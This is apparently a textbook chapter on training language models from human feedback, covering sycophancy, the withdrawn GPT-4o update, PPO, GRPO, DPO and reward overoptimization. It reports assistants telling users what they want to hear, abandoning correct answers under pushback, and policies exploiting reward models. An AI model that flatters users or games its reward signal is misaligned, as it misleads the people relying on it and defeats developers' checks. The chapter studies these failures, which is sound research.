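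### How raters' preferences become sycophancy

A reward model reinforces whatever its raters tend to reward, including behavior nobody intended. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected the cause was their instruction to raters to reward humility about uncertain claims.

The best-studied behavior of this kind is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. They often abandoned correct answers when the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of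 questions. Later models were also sycophantic. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a later test of seven model families in which, when a user stated an opinion, the models agreed with a wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average.

To find out whether raters were responsible, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 described how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A simple statistical model used these descriptions to predict which reply the rater had chosen. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user was consistently among the features that best predicted the raters' choices. But truthfulness also improved a reply's chances of being chosen, and no single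 feature changed those chances by more than about six percentage points.

The researchers also wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a common misconception. Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive, sycophantic reply above a simple correction 95% of the time. This comparison gave the sycophantic replies an advantage, because each was the best of 4,096 attempts and the corrections gave no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers, who couldn't look anything up, also preferred the truthful replies overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

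More recent evidence suggests that raters are only partly to blame for sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. They had a language model grade how agreeable replies were in three sets of human comparisons and check whether the user's claim was valid. In the Anthropic dataset, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 percentage points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on anonymous replies, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries designed to capture diverse values. Much of the preference for agreement occurred in cases where agreeing was appropriate.

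The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. When a user made an invalid moral claim, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Chatbot Arena's voters are real users judging replies to their own messages, which may be why they favoured agreement so much more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that if most users in a dataset are right, a reward model may learn from appropriate agreement to favour agreement in general, including with users who are wrong.

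Training can also turn a weak preference among raters into a strong one in the policy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied an idealised version of RLHF that multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Here r is the reply's score and β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. If replies that agree with the user tend to score higher than corrections, they become more common.

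Suppose a model endorses a user's false claim in 30% of its replies, and raters prefer the endorsement to a correction 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the endorsement then scores only 0.2 points more than the correction. If every endorsement has this advantage over every correction, training raises the share of endorsements to 34% with β at 1 and to 76% with β at 10. Actual training doesn't follow the formula exactly, but the calculation shows how a near-even split among raters can lead a model to endorse the false claim in most of its replies.

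Shapira and colleagues also found that optimisation can favour endorsements of false claims even when corrections score higher on average. Strong optimisation gives most weight to the very highest scores, so a few exceptionally persuasive endorsements can outweigh many slightly better corrections. Training has much less to amplify if the model almost never endorsed false claims beforehand.

Sharma and colleagues' experiments on Claude 2 gave less clear-cut results than this theory might suggest. During reinforcement learning, the model came to give more biased feedback and repeat users' mistakes more often, but some other forms of sycophancy did not increase. The model was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

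### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began the release on Thursday, April 24 and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had decided something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

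The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It noted that users' feedback can favour more agreeable replies. As in Chatbot Arena, these users rate replies about their own beliefs or plans, whereas the crowd-workers in Sharma and colleagues' experiment judged replies about a stranger's misconception.

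OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the version because of the users' positive response. It later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because it relied on the same kind of approval as the new reward.

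The episode is good evidence that a change in rewards can alter a widely used model within a single update, but weaker evidence that the thumbs-up button was responsible. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations, and described its explanation as an early assessment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that personal information can increase inappropriate agreement without further training. Across 14 models, placing a description of the user directly before the question increased such agreement by about seven percentage points.

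OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when trials with users go well.

### Attempts to correct the scores

Several proposals start with the data. Having more than one person judge each comparison would at least show where raters disagree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters, then rebalancing the comparisons so that they don't reward agreeing with the user when a correction is needed.

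Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, instead adjust the scores of a finished reward model. They add a small network, less than 3% of the original's size, that learns which scores are plausible for a given embedding. For each new reply, their program moves the original score towards the most plausible value. On a test of choosing the less harmful of two replies, accuracy rose from 52.1% to 58.1%, and the average over four tests of helpfulness and harmlessness rose from 42.7% to 46.0%. Three methods that combined several reward models did slightly worse on average than the original model alone.

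Before training the small network, Lochab and Zhang discarded every comparison that the original reward model had ranked differently from the rater, about a quarter of the data. This removes careless answers but also sincere minority opinions, and it is impossible to tell the two apart from a single choice.

Other remedies target sycophancy directly. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic, while otherwise keeping the model as close as possible to what ordinary training would produce. Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, inserting an exchange into each conversation before Claude 2's reward model scored it. In that exchange, the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant promises to give them.

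They tested this on a model that had been told to be sycophantic, generating 4,096 replies to each misconception and keeping the highest-scoring one. The inserted exchange made the selected replies somewhat more truthful, but still far less truthful than those chosen by an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. For the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary reward model picked a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for the ideal judge, which presumably did so only when none of the replies was truthful.

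Much of that difference comes from knowing what is true. When the misconceptions were hard, the crowd-workers in the same study often didn't know either, so more comparisons from people like them might not have helped. Casper and colleagues count people's difficulty in judging hard tasks as another fundamental limit of the method. Sharma and colleagues concluded that developers need ways of overseeing models that go beyond the unaided judgement of non-experts, such as helping raters check what they read.

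## Training a model against the learned reward

A reward model can improve a chatbot's replies without further training if a program keeps only the highest-scoring of several replies, a method called best-of-n sampling. This works well, but choosing from 16 replies requires 16 times as much computing for every answer. Developers therefore usually train the policy itself to write high-scoring replies.

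The reward model's scores are reliable only for text like its training examples. With enough training against these scores, the policy drifts towards replies that score well for the wrong reasons. The standard training objective is designed to limit this drift.

### Reward minus a penalty

Training looks for the policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

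Here x is a prompt, y is a reply generated by the policy, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that reply. E is the average over prompts and replies. The reference model, π_ref, is usually a frozen copy of the policy taken after supervised fine-tuning.

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over the policy's own replies, of

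log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives reply y to prompt x. A reply that the policy is ten times as likely to write as the reference model adds log 10, or 2.3, to this average. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical and can never be negative. The number β sets the price of moving away. If β is zero, only the score counts, and if β is very large, the policy hardly changes.

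*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety. Without it, the best policy would always give the same highest-scoring reply to a given prompt.

Although the reward model is a neural network, the effect of each of the policy's parameters on the score can't be calculated directly, because the policy chooses discrete words. A reply can contain "cat" or "dog" but nothing in between, so the score doesn't change smoothly as the parameters change. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it requires only the replies' scores.

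### One PPO update, step by step

The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimization (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI described it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and first tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Ouyang and colleagues later used it to train InstructGPT.

In each update, the policy first generates replies to a batch of prompts, and the program records the probability of each token as it is sampled. The reward model then scores each finished reply. Suppose one reply scores 2.0.

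The program then computes the penalty. For each token, it divides the policy's probability by the reference model's and takes the logarithm. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.25, the result is log 2, or 0.69. The sum of these numbers is the log ratio for the whole reply, and the penalty is that sum multiplied by β. If the sum is 8 and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.8 and the reply's reward falls from 2.0 to 1.2.

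Whether 1.2 is a good result depends on the prompt, since some prompts are much easier than others. PPO therefore trains another network, the value function, to predict the reward from the text so far. If it predicted 0.7, the reply did 0.5 better than expected, and this difference is called the advantage. The program estimates an advantage for every token, because the prediction changes as the reply goes on.

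Finally, training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. For each token, it tries to increase

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where A is the advantage and ρ is the token's new probability divided by the one the program recorded. The clip function keeps ρ between the two limits. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.10. If its advantage is positive, raising the probability above 0.12 brings no further gain. If its advantage is negative, lowering the probability below 0.08 brings no further gain either. Taking the minimum means that the limit applies only to improvements. If an update accidentally makes a good token less likely, the formula still counts the full loss, and training can correct it.

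Clipping lets the program make several passes over the same batch, which saves a lot of time generating new replies. Without a limit, repeated passes can change the policy too much. Schulman and colleagues compared the alternatives on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale on which a random policy scored 0 and the best result on each task scored 1. Clipping with ε at 0.2 averaged 0.82. With no limit on the updates, the average was −0.39, because on one task the policy ended up much worse than random. Replacing clipping with a penalty on each update's KL divergence from the previous policy gave averages between 0.62 and 0.74.

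Clipping limits how much the policy changes in one update, but many small updates can still move it far from the reference model. The KL penalty in the training objective limits that total distance.

### What GRPO replaces

Training a language model with PPO requires four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. The value function is usually about as large as the policy. It is also hard to train, because the reward model normally gives a score only at the end of a reply, while the value function has to make a prediction at every token.

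The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced an alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO drops the value function and instead samples a group of replies to the same prompt and compares their scores. It subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage for every token in that reply. If four replies score 0, 1, 1 and 2, their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. If all the replies score the same, the advantages are all zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

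GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but usually applies the KL penalty separately instead of subtracting it from the reward. As Lambert points out, it saves the memory that the value function would occupy, but developers often sample many more replies per prompt. DeepSeek's researchers sampled 64. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 46.8% on MATH, a test of competition problems, before reinforcement learning and 51.7% afterward. These scores don't show whether PPO would have done as well. DeepSeek later used GRPO for its general-purpose model, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

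Some newer versions leave out the KL penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), for example, omits it when training a model to solve mathematics problems with tools. A program checks the answers by rule, and this check is harder to exploit than a reward model's score, so keeping the trained model close to the reference model matters less.

### The best possible policy

The objective has an exact solution. For a given reward model and a given β, the best policy is

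π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

This multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by e^(r/β), then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible replies, so that the new probabilities add up to one.

The proof is short. The reward r is the same as β · log e^(r/β), so it can move inside the logarithm in the KL term. For one prompt, the objective becomes

−β · average of log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)) )

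The denominator inside the logarithm equals Z(x) · π*(y|x). Substituting this gives

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy does not affect β · log Z(x), and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when the divergence is zero. That happens only when π equals π*.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible replies, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3. With β at 1, the multipliers are e^0 = 1, e^1 = 2.72 and e^3 = 20.1. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives 0.60, 0.82 and 2.01, which add up to 3.42. Dividing each by 3.42 gives the new probabilities, 0.18, 0.24 and 0.59.

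| Policy | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | Average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Best policy, β = 10 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.005 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 2.00 | 0.77 |
| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 2.86 | 1.95 |

With β at 1, the best policy has a reward of 2.00 and a penalty of 0.77, which leaves 1.23. A policy that always chose C would have a reward of 3 but a penalty of 2.30, which leaves 0.70. The reference model would score 0.60. The best policy therefore still sometimes gives the lower-scoring replies.

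The formula also shows that training can't introduce a reply that the reference model gives a probability of exactly zero, however high its score. Adding the same constant to the scores of all three replies doesn't change their probabilities, because it multiplies each reply's term and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels. Shapira and colleagues used this formula in their analysis of sycophancy, but their β is one divided by the β here, so a larger value means stronger optimisation.

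In practice, nobody can calculate Z(x) for a language model because there are too many possible replies. PPO and GRPO instead move the policy towards the solution by sampling.

### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to use the formula without calculating Z(x). They rearranged it to express the reward in terms of the best policy:

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

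The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two replies' scores. Both replies answer the same prompt, so β · log Z(x) is the same for both and cancels out:

r_A − r_B = β · log( π*(A|x) / π_ref(A|x) ) − β · log( π*(B|x) / π_ref(B|x) )

In the three-reply example with β at 1, the log ratio is log(0.59/0.10), or 1.77, for C and log(0.24/0.30), or −0.23, for B. The difference is 2, which equals the gap between the replies' scores of 3 and 1.

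Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not need a separate reward model. It substitutes the right-hand side of the equation into the Bradley-Terry formula, with the policy being trained in place of π*, and minimises the usual reward-model loss. Training therefore adjusts the policy directly to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The log ratios act as scores, which explains the paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

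Each DPO update makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely. The adjustment is larger when the policy's implied scores rank the two replies the wrong way round. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler version without this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

DPO needs only two networks, the policy and the reference model, and the policy doesn't have to generate text during training. A developer can collect comparisons once, or download an existing set, and then train the policy with what is essentially supervised learning.

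### DPO against PPO

In their first tests, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO. They trained models to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with an automatic classifier supplying the true reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO could use the true reward directly. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to a human-written summary about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. People who compared the two chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time.

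The models in these experiments had at most 6 billion parameters, and the PPO results depended on how well the researchers set up PPO. For dialogue, they couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to beat the pretrained model, so they used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute for PPO.

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), Xu, Fu and colleagues tuned PPO more carefully and reached the opposite conclusion. PPO beat DPO in all their tests, from dialogue to competitive programming. The changes that helped most were putting the advantages on a common scale, using large batches, and slowly updating the reference model during training.

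They also identified a weakness in DPO's loss. Suppose the reference model gives replies A and B with 50% probability each and never gives reply C, and the dataset contains a single comparison, in which the rater preferred A to B. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once B's probability is zero, regardless of which replies receive that probability instead. A policy that gives A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore minimizes the loss, even though no one has judged C. PPO can't produce this policy because the KL penalty for giving C would be infinite.

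Real language models rarely give a reply a probability of exactly zero, so this example is extreme. But Xu and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem in a small simulation with eight prompts and eight replies. DPO raised the probability of one reply that was missing from the comparisons from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some of the missing replies, but PPO kept their probabilities low because it applied the KL penalty to whatever the policy produced.

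### Old data and fresh data

DPO and PPO differ both in their formulas and in where their replies come from, so comparing them doesn't on its own show which difference matters. PPO is online, so it learns from replies the current policy has just written. Standard DPO is offline and learns from a fixed set of replies. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) reports a clear advantage for online training that neither the quality nor the coverage of the offline data could fully explain. Policies trained offline were better at telling which of two replies was preferred but worse at writing good ones. Using larger policies didn't close the gap between online and offline training.

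DPO can also run online. The policy regularly writes new replies, a reward model or automatic checker picks better and worse ones, and DPO trains on those pairs. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested several versions on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. For mathematics, a program checked the answers. For general requests, an existing reward model scored the replies, and GPT-4 later judged the results in the AlpacaEval test.

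| Training | Correct answers on Math500 | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, new replies from a copy updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, new replies from the current policy | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

The large difference is between offline DPO and the methods below it. In mathematics, the three versions that used new replies did about equally well, and even replies from a copy of the policy up to 100 steps old were good enough. On general requests, online DPO beat GRPO on AlpacaEval, but GRPO scored higher on another test when GPT-4o was the judge. In these experiments, fresh replies mattered more than the choice between DPO and reinforcement learning, but generating and judging them during training removed much of DPO's simplicity.

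Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. If the original model rarely writes the best replies, a fixed dataset contains few useful comparisons involving them. In online training, the first batch improves the model a little, so the next batch contains more good replies and is more informative. In the paper's simplified setting, halving the remaining error can require four times as many comparisons offline, but takes only a fixed number of extra batches online. The proof assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and that each batch is large enough.

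*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the preferred replies and much less on that of the rejected ones. This fits Kim and colleagues' explanation, since a better policy produces better replies to choose from.

Online training isn't always better, though. In an experiment in *CroCo* (2026), which concerns training across languages, offline DPO improved the model within 200 steps and kept the gain, while online DPO stayed close to where it started. *CroCo* attributes the difference to online training repeatedly optimising against the reward model's scores and exploiting its biases, whereas offline training used the scores only once, to label the data. Lanchantin and colleagues also used a separate reward model and got the opposite result, so offline training isn't better in general. Which method works better may depend on how well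 the reward model judges the replies that the policy starts to write.

### How the score rises while quality falls

Training against a reward model for too long can make the policy worse. This is called overoptimization, and it is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The endless *Pong* rally and the loopholes that Ibarz and colleagues found in Atari games were early cases.

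Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect systematically. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. They used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored its replies with the gold model.

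At first, both scores rose. Then the gold score levelled off and fell while the proxy score kept rising, so someone watching only the proxy would have thought training was still going well.

The researchers found that simple formulas described the gold score. They used d, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, as a measure of distance. The gain in gold score was approximately

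d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n sampling

d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning

The number a measures how quickly the score improves at the start, and b measures how quickly overoptimization reduces the gain. Both depend on the reward model and the method. With best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the gain declines more slowly and reaches zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

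Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies per prompt. It still predicted the gold score well when they then tested it with up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement.

With larger proxy reward models, b fell smoothly, so the gold score peaked higher and declined more slowly afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a stayed almost the same across sizes. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

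The size of the policy made less difference than the researchers expected. They compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started better and gained less from training, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same for both.

Two mechanisms help explain the curves. The first is noise. Suppose a reward model's score is a reply's true quality plus a random error that varies just as much, and both follow a normal distribution. A reply that scores four points above average is then only two points better on average, because choosing high scores also selects errors that raise the score. This makes the gain smaller than the score suggests, but it can't make quality fall. The second mechanism, a breakdown in the relationship between score and quality, can. If longer replies were usually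 better in the training data, for example, the reward model may continue to reward length after it has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues thought this second mechanism caused most of the decline.

Their experiment leaves out rater error. The gold model's preferences are correct by definition, whereas real raters can prefer a reply that only looks right. A policy trained on raters' choices could therefore get worse even if the reward model predicted those choices perfectly.

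### Overoptimization since 2022

DPO is also prone to overoptimization, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues wondered whether this explained a slight late decline in one of their experiments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for the length of replies did not remove the effect and may have made it worse.

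Gao and colleagues couldn't find an equally neat formula for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

√( min(log M, K) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. The smaller of log M and K sets the limit. If K is too small, the policy can't make full use of the data, and if K is much larger than log M, training risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises log M by 2.3, so it justifies only a modest increase in K.

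They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score rose in line with the square root of log M, which explained 95% to 99% of the variation in most of the tests. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fit almost as well, so the exact form is less certain than the general pattern of diminishing returns. The experiments selected or reweighted existing replies instead of training a policy, and used no human raters.

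### What the countermeasures achieve

The simplest defence is to stop training early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had much the same effect. A higher penalty slowed the policy's drift, but at any given KL divergence the gold score was the same as without a penalty. The proxy score was higher, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores. The researchers warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings, and they left the penalty out of their other reinforcement learning runs.

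Stopping early preserves the gain at the peak only if the developer knows where the peak is. With real users there is no gold score, so someone has to check samples from the policy as training continues. A limit on KL divergence that worked for one method may be wrong for another. Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement, partly because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward.

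Another defence is to use several reward models, as Christiano and colleagues did. They averaged the scores, but one can also take the lowest, so that a bad reply scores well only if every model overrates it. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies in which such ensembles reduced overoptimization. According to the title of one, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share, and models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share some.

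Fresh labels, which the 2017 experiments already relied on, deal with the cause more directly. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by dividing training into k rounds, each covering a distance of d/k with a new reward model. Adding up the gains from all the rounds gives

d · (a − b · log d + b · log k)

The predicted improvement over a single round is b · d · log k, so going from one round to four should help as much as going from four to sixteen. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The formula breaks down when each round becomes very short. New labels don't remove the loss from random errors, which is part of a.

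The prediction agrees with what Ibarz and colleagues saw in Atari, where continued comparisons prevented lasting exploitation. *DeepSeekMath* describes a similar approach for GRPO, in which the reward model is retrained on the policy's latest output, mixed with 10% of older data, and the current policy then becomes the new reference model. Changing the reference model lets the policy move further from its starting point, so the reward model has to be updated as the policy's output changes.

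### What kind of model this can train

PPO and GRPO need a model they can sample from, because each update uses outputs the policy has just produced. They also need the probability of each output, or a good approximation, because training changes those probabilities. The KL penalty requires a reference distribution for the model to stay near, but developers can omit it, as they do in some systems that check answers with rules.

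DPO still needs the policy's probabilities and the reference distribution, because its loss compares the two. It doesn't need to sample from the policy during training. The replies can come from an old dataset or a different model, as long as the policy can assign a probability to each one. Online DPO also needs to sample from the policy.

Language models easily meet all these conditions, because multiplying the probabilities of a reply's tokens gives the exact probability of the whole reply. This calculation is impractical for many image generators, so versions of DPO and GRPO for images use approximations. An encoder that always returns the same embedding for the same input has no alternative outputs to sample or probabilities to adjust, unless a developer adds randomness to its output.

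## How human feedback taught language models to follow instructions

In 2019, two years after the robot and Atari experiments, OpenAI applied the same method to a large language model. The first language models trained this way learned narrow tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone or summarising a post. By 2022 the company had used the method to train InstructGPT, which could attempt almost any written request, and then ChatGPT.

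### Why a good predictor can be a poor assistant

Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more writing assignments, including one about a child with an imaginary friend. This is a reasonable prediction, because web pages with one writing exercise often have several. When the researchers asked what a list in a piece of code was for, GPT-3 listed four multiple-choice answers without picking one. They chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, but GPT-3 answered the coding question about half the time.

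Users could get better results by writing a prompt that the answer would naturally continue, for example by putting a few questions and answers before their own question. This technique, few-shot prompting, helps a good deal, but users have to know about it. To test GPT-3 fairly, two of the InstructGPT researchers each spent an hour looking for the best opening text for the prompt, and the team kept the one its reward model scored highest.

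Supervised fine-tuning on good answers also helps, but it still trains the model to predict the next token. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, point out that this objective does not distinguish serious errors from trivial ones, so it may penalise an invented fact no more than an unexpected synonym. The model must also imitate every example, including the bad ones. A reward model can penalise the invented fact heavily and the synonym not at all, if raters notice the difference.

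### Cheerful stories and copied summaries

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) started with the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. In two of the tasks, the model continued a passage from a book, and raters picked the most cheerful of four continuations in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. The KL penalty kept the text coherent, so raters could concentrate on style.

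With training on only 5,000 comparisons, raters preferred the model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 comparisons made almost no difference. The team also trained a model with an automatic reward from a classifier that recognised positive Amazon reviews. Raters preferred the model trained on human choices 77% of the time, presumably because a happy scene in a novel has little in common with a positive product review.

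Summarisation worked less well. The team trained models to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, using 60,000 comparisons for the largest runs, but the models mostly learned to copy. They copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. The copying was somewhat selective. The Reddit model began its summary with the post's first three words in 28% of cases, but in only 0.2% when the post opened with a word such as "hi" or "okay".

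Raters preferred the trained model's copied summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. But they chose a program that copied the first three sentences of the source over the model 55% of the time on Reddit and 60% on news.

Part of the explanation is that copying is a safe way to be accurate. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from the model that copied, and found that 26 and 29 were accurate. A model trained on human-written summaries produced only 8 and 19 accurate ones, because it paraphrased badly and often swapped people's names. The researchers instructed raters to penalise invented information but didn't mention copying.

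Raters also preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were mainly checking whether the text came from the source, which is quick to do. Raters worked while the policy was training, so by the time the team identified a careless rater, some of that rater's answers had already gone into the reward model. When choosing the best of four samples, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with the raters less than half the time.

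The 96% figure is therefore better evidence that the policy had learned the raters' habits than that it wrote good summaries. The researchers warned that, for this reason, it is "perilous" to use the same pool of people to train a model and to judge it.

A coding error also showed how closely a policy can follow its reward. It reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever raters disliked. It also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, which kept the text fluent. The researchers had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote only that kind of text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

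### Better raters, better summaries

Stiennon and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, returned to Reddit summaries with larger models and changed how they worked with raters. They collected comparisons in large batches between rounds of training, which gave them time to check the answers. New raters did paid practice and saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Later, raters could ask questions in a chat room, come to office hours or discuss disagreements by video call. The team kept the good raters for the whole project and dismissed the worst.

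Raters also had to write down what they understood from each summary before seeing the original post. Someone who has just read a post can easily fill in what a vague summary leaves out, so this step exposed ambiguities that raters might otherwise have missed. By the end, raters agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

The team collected about 65,000 comparisons and trained models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They measured success by how often people preferred a model's summary to the one the post's author had written. The smaller model won 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only supervised fine-tuning.

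In one example, a 20-year-old about to go on a first date posts a request for advice. The supervised model's summary said they were going to the beach with a girl they had met a few days earlier. The summary from the model trained on comparisons added that it was their first date ever, that they would cycle there and that they were nervous and excited. Raters scored summaries for accuracy, coherence and coverage of the important points, and coverage improved most.

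The trained models wrote longer summaries, which can cover more. Length accounted for about a third of the larger model's advantage over its supervised counterpart. Even after a correction for length, people preferred the larger model's summaries to the original authors' about 65% of the time. However, the reward model was biased towards length. When a person improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time.

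The models also did well on news articles, although they had trained only on Reddit posts, about two-thirds of which concerned relationships. The larger model nearly matched one of the same size that had trained on news summaries, while writing summaries about half as long. It is therefore unlikely to have learned only the quirks of Reddit.

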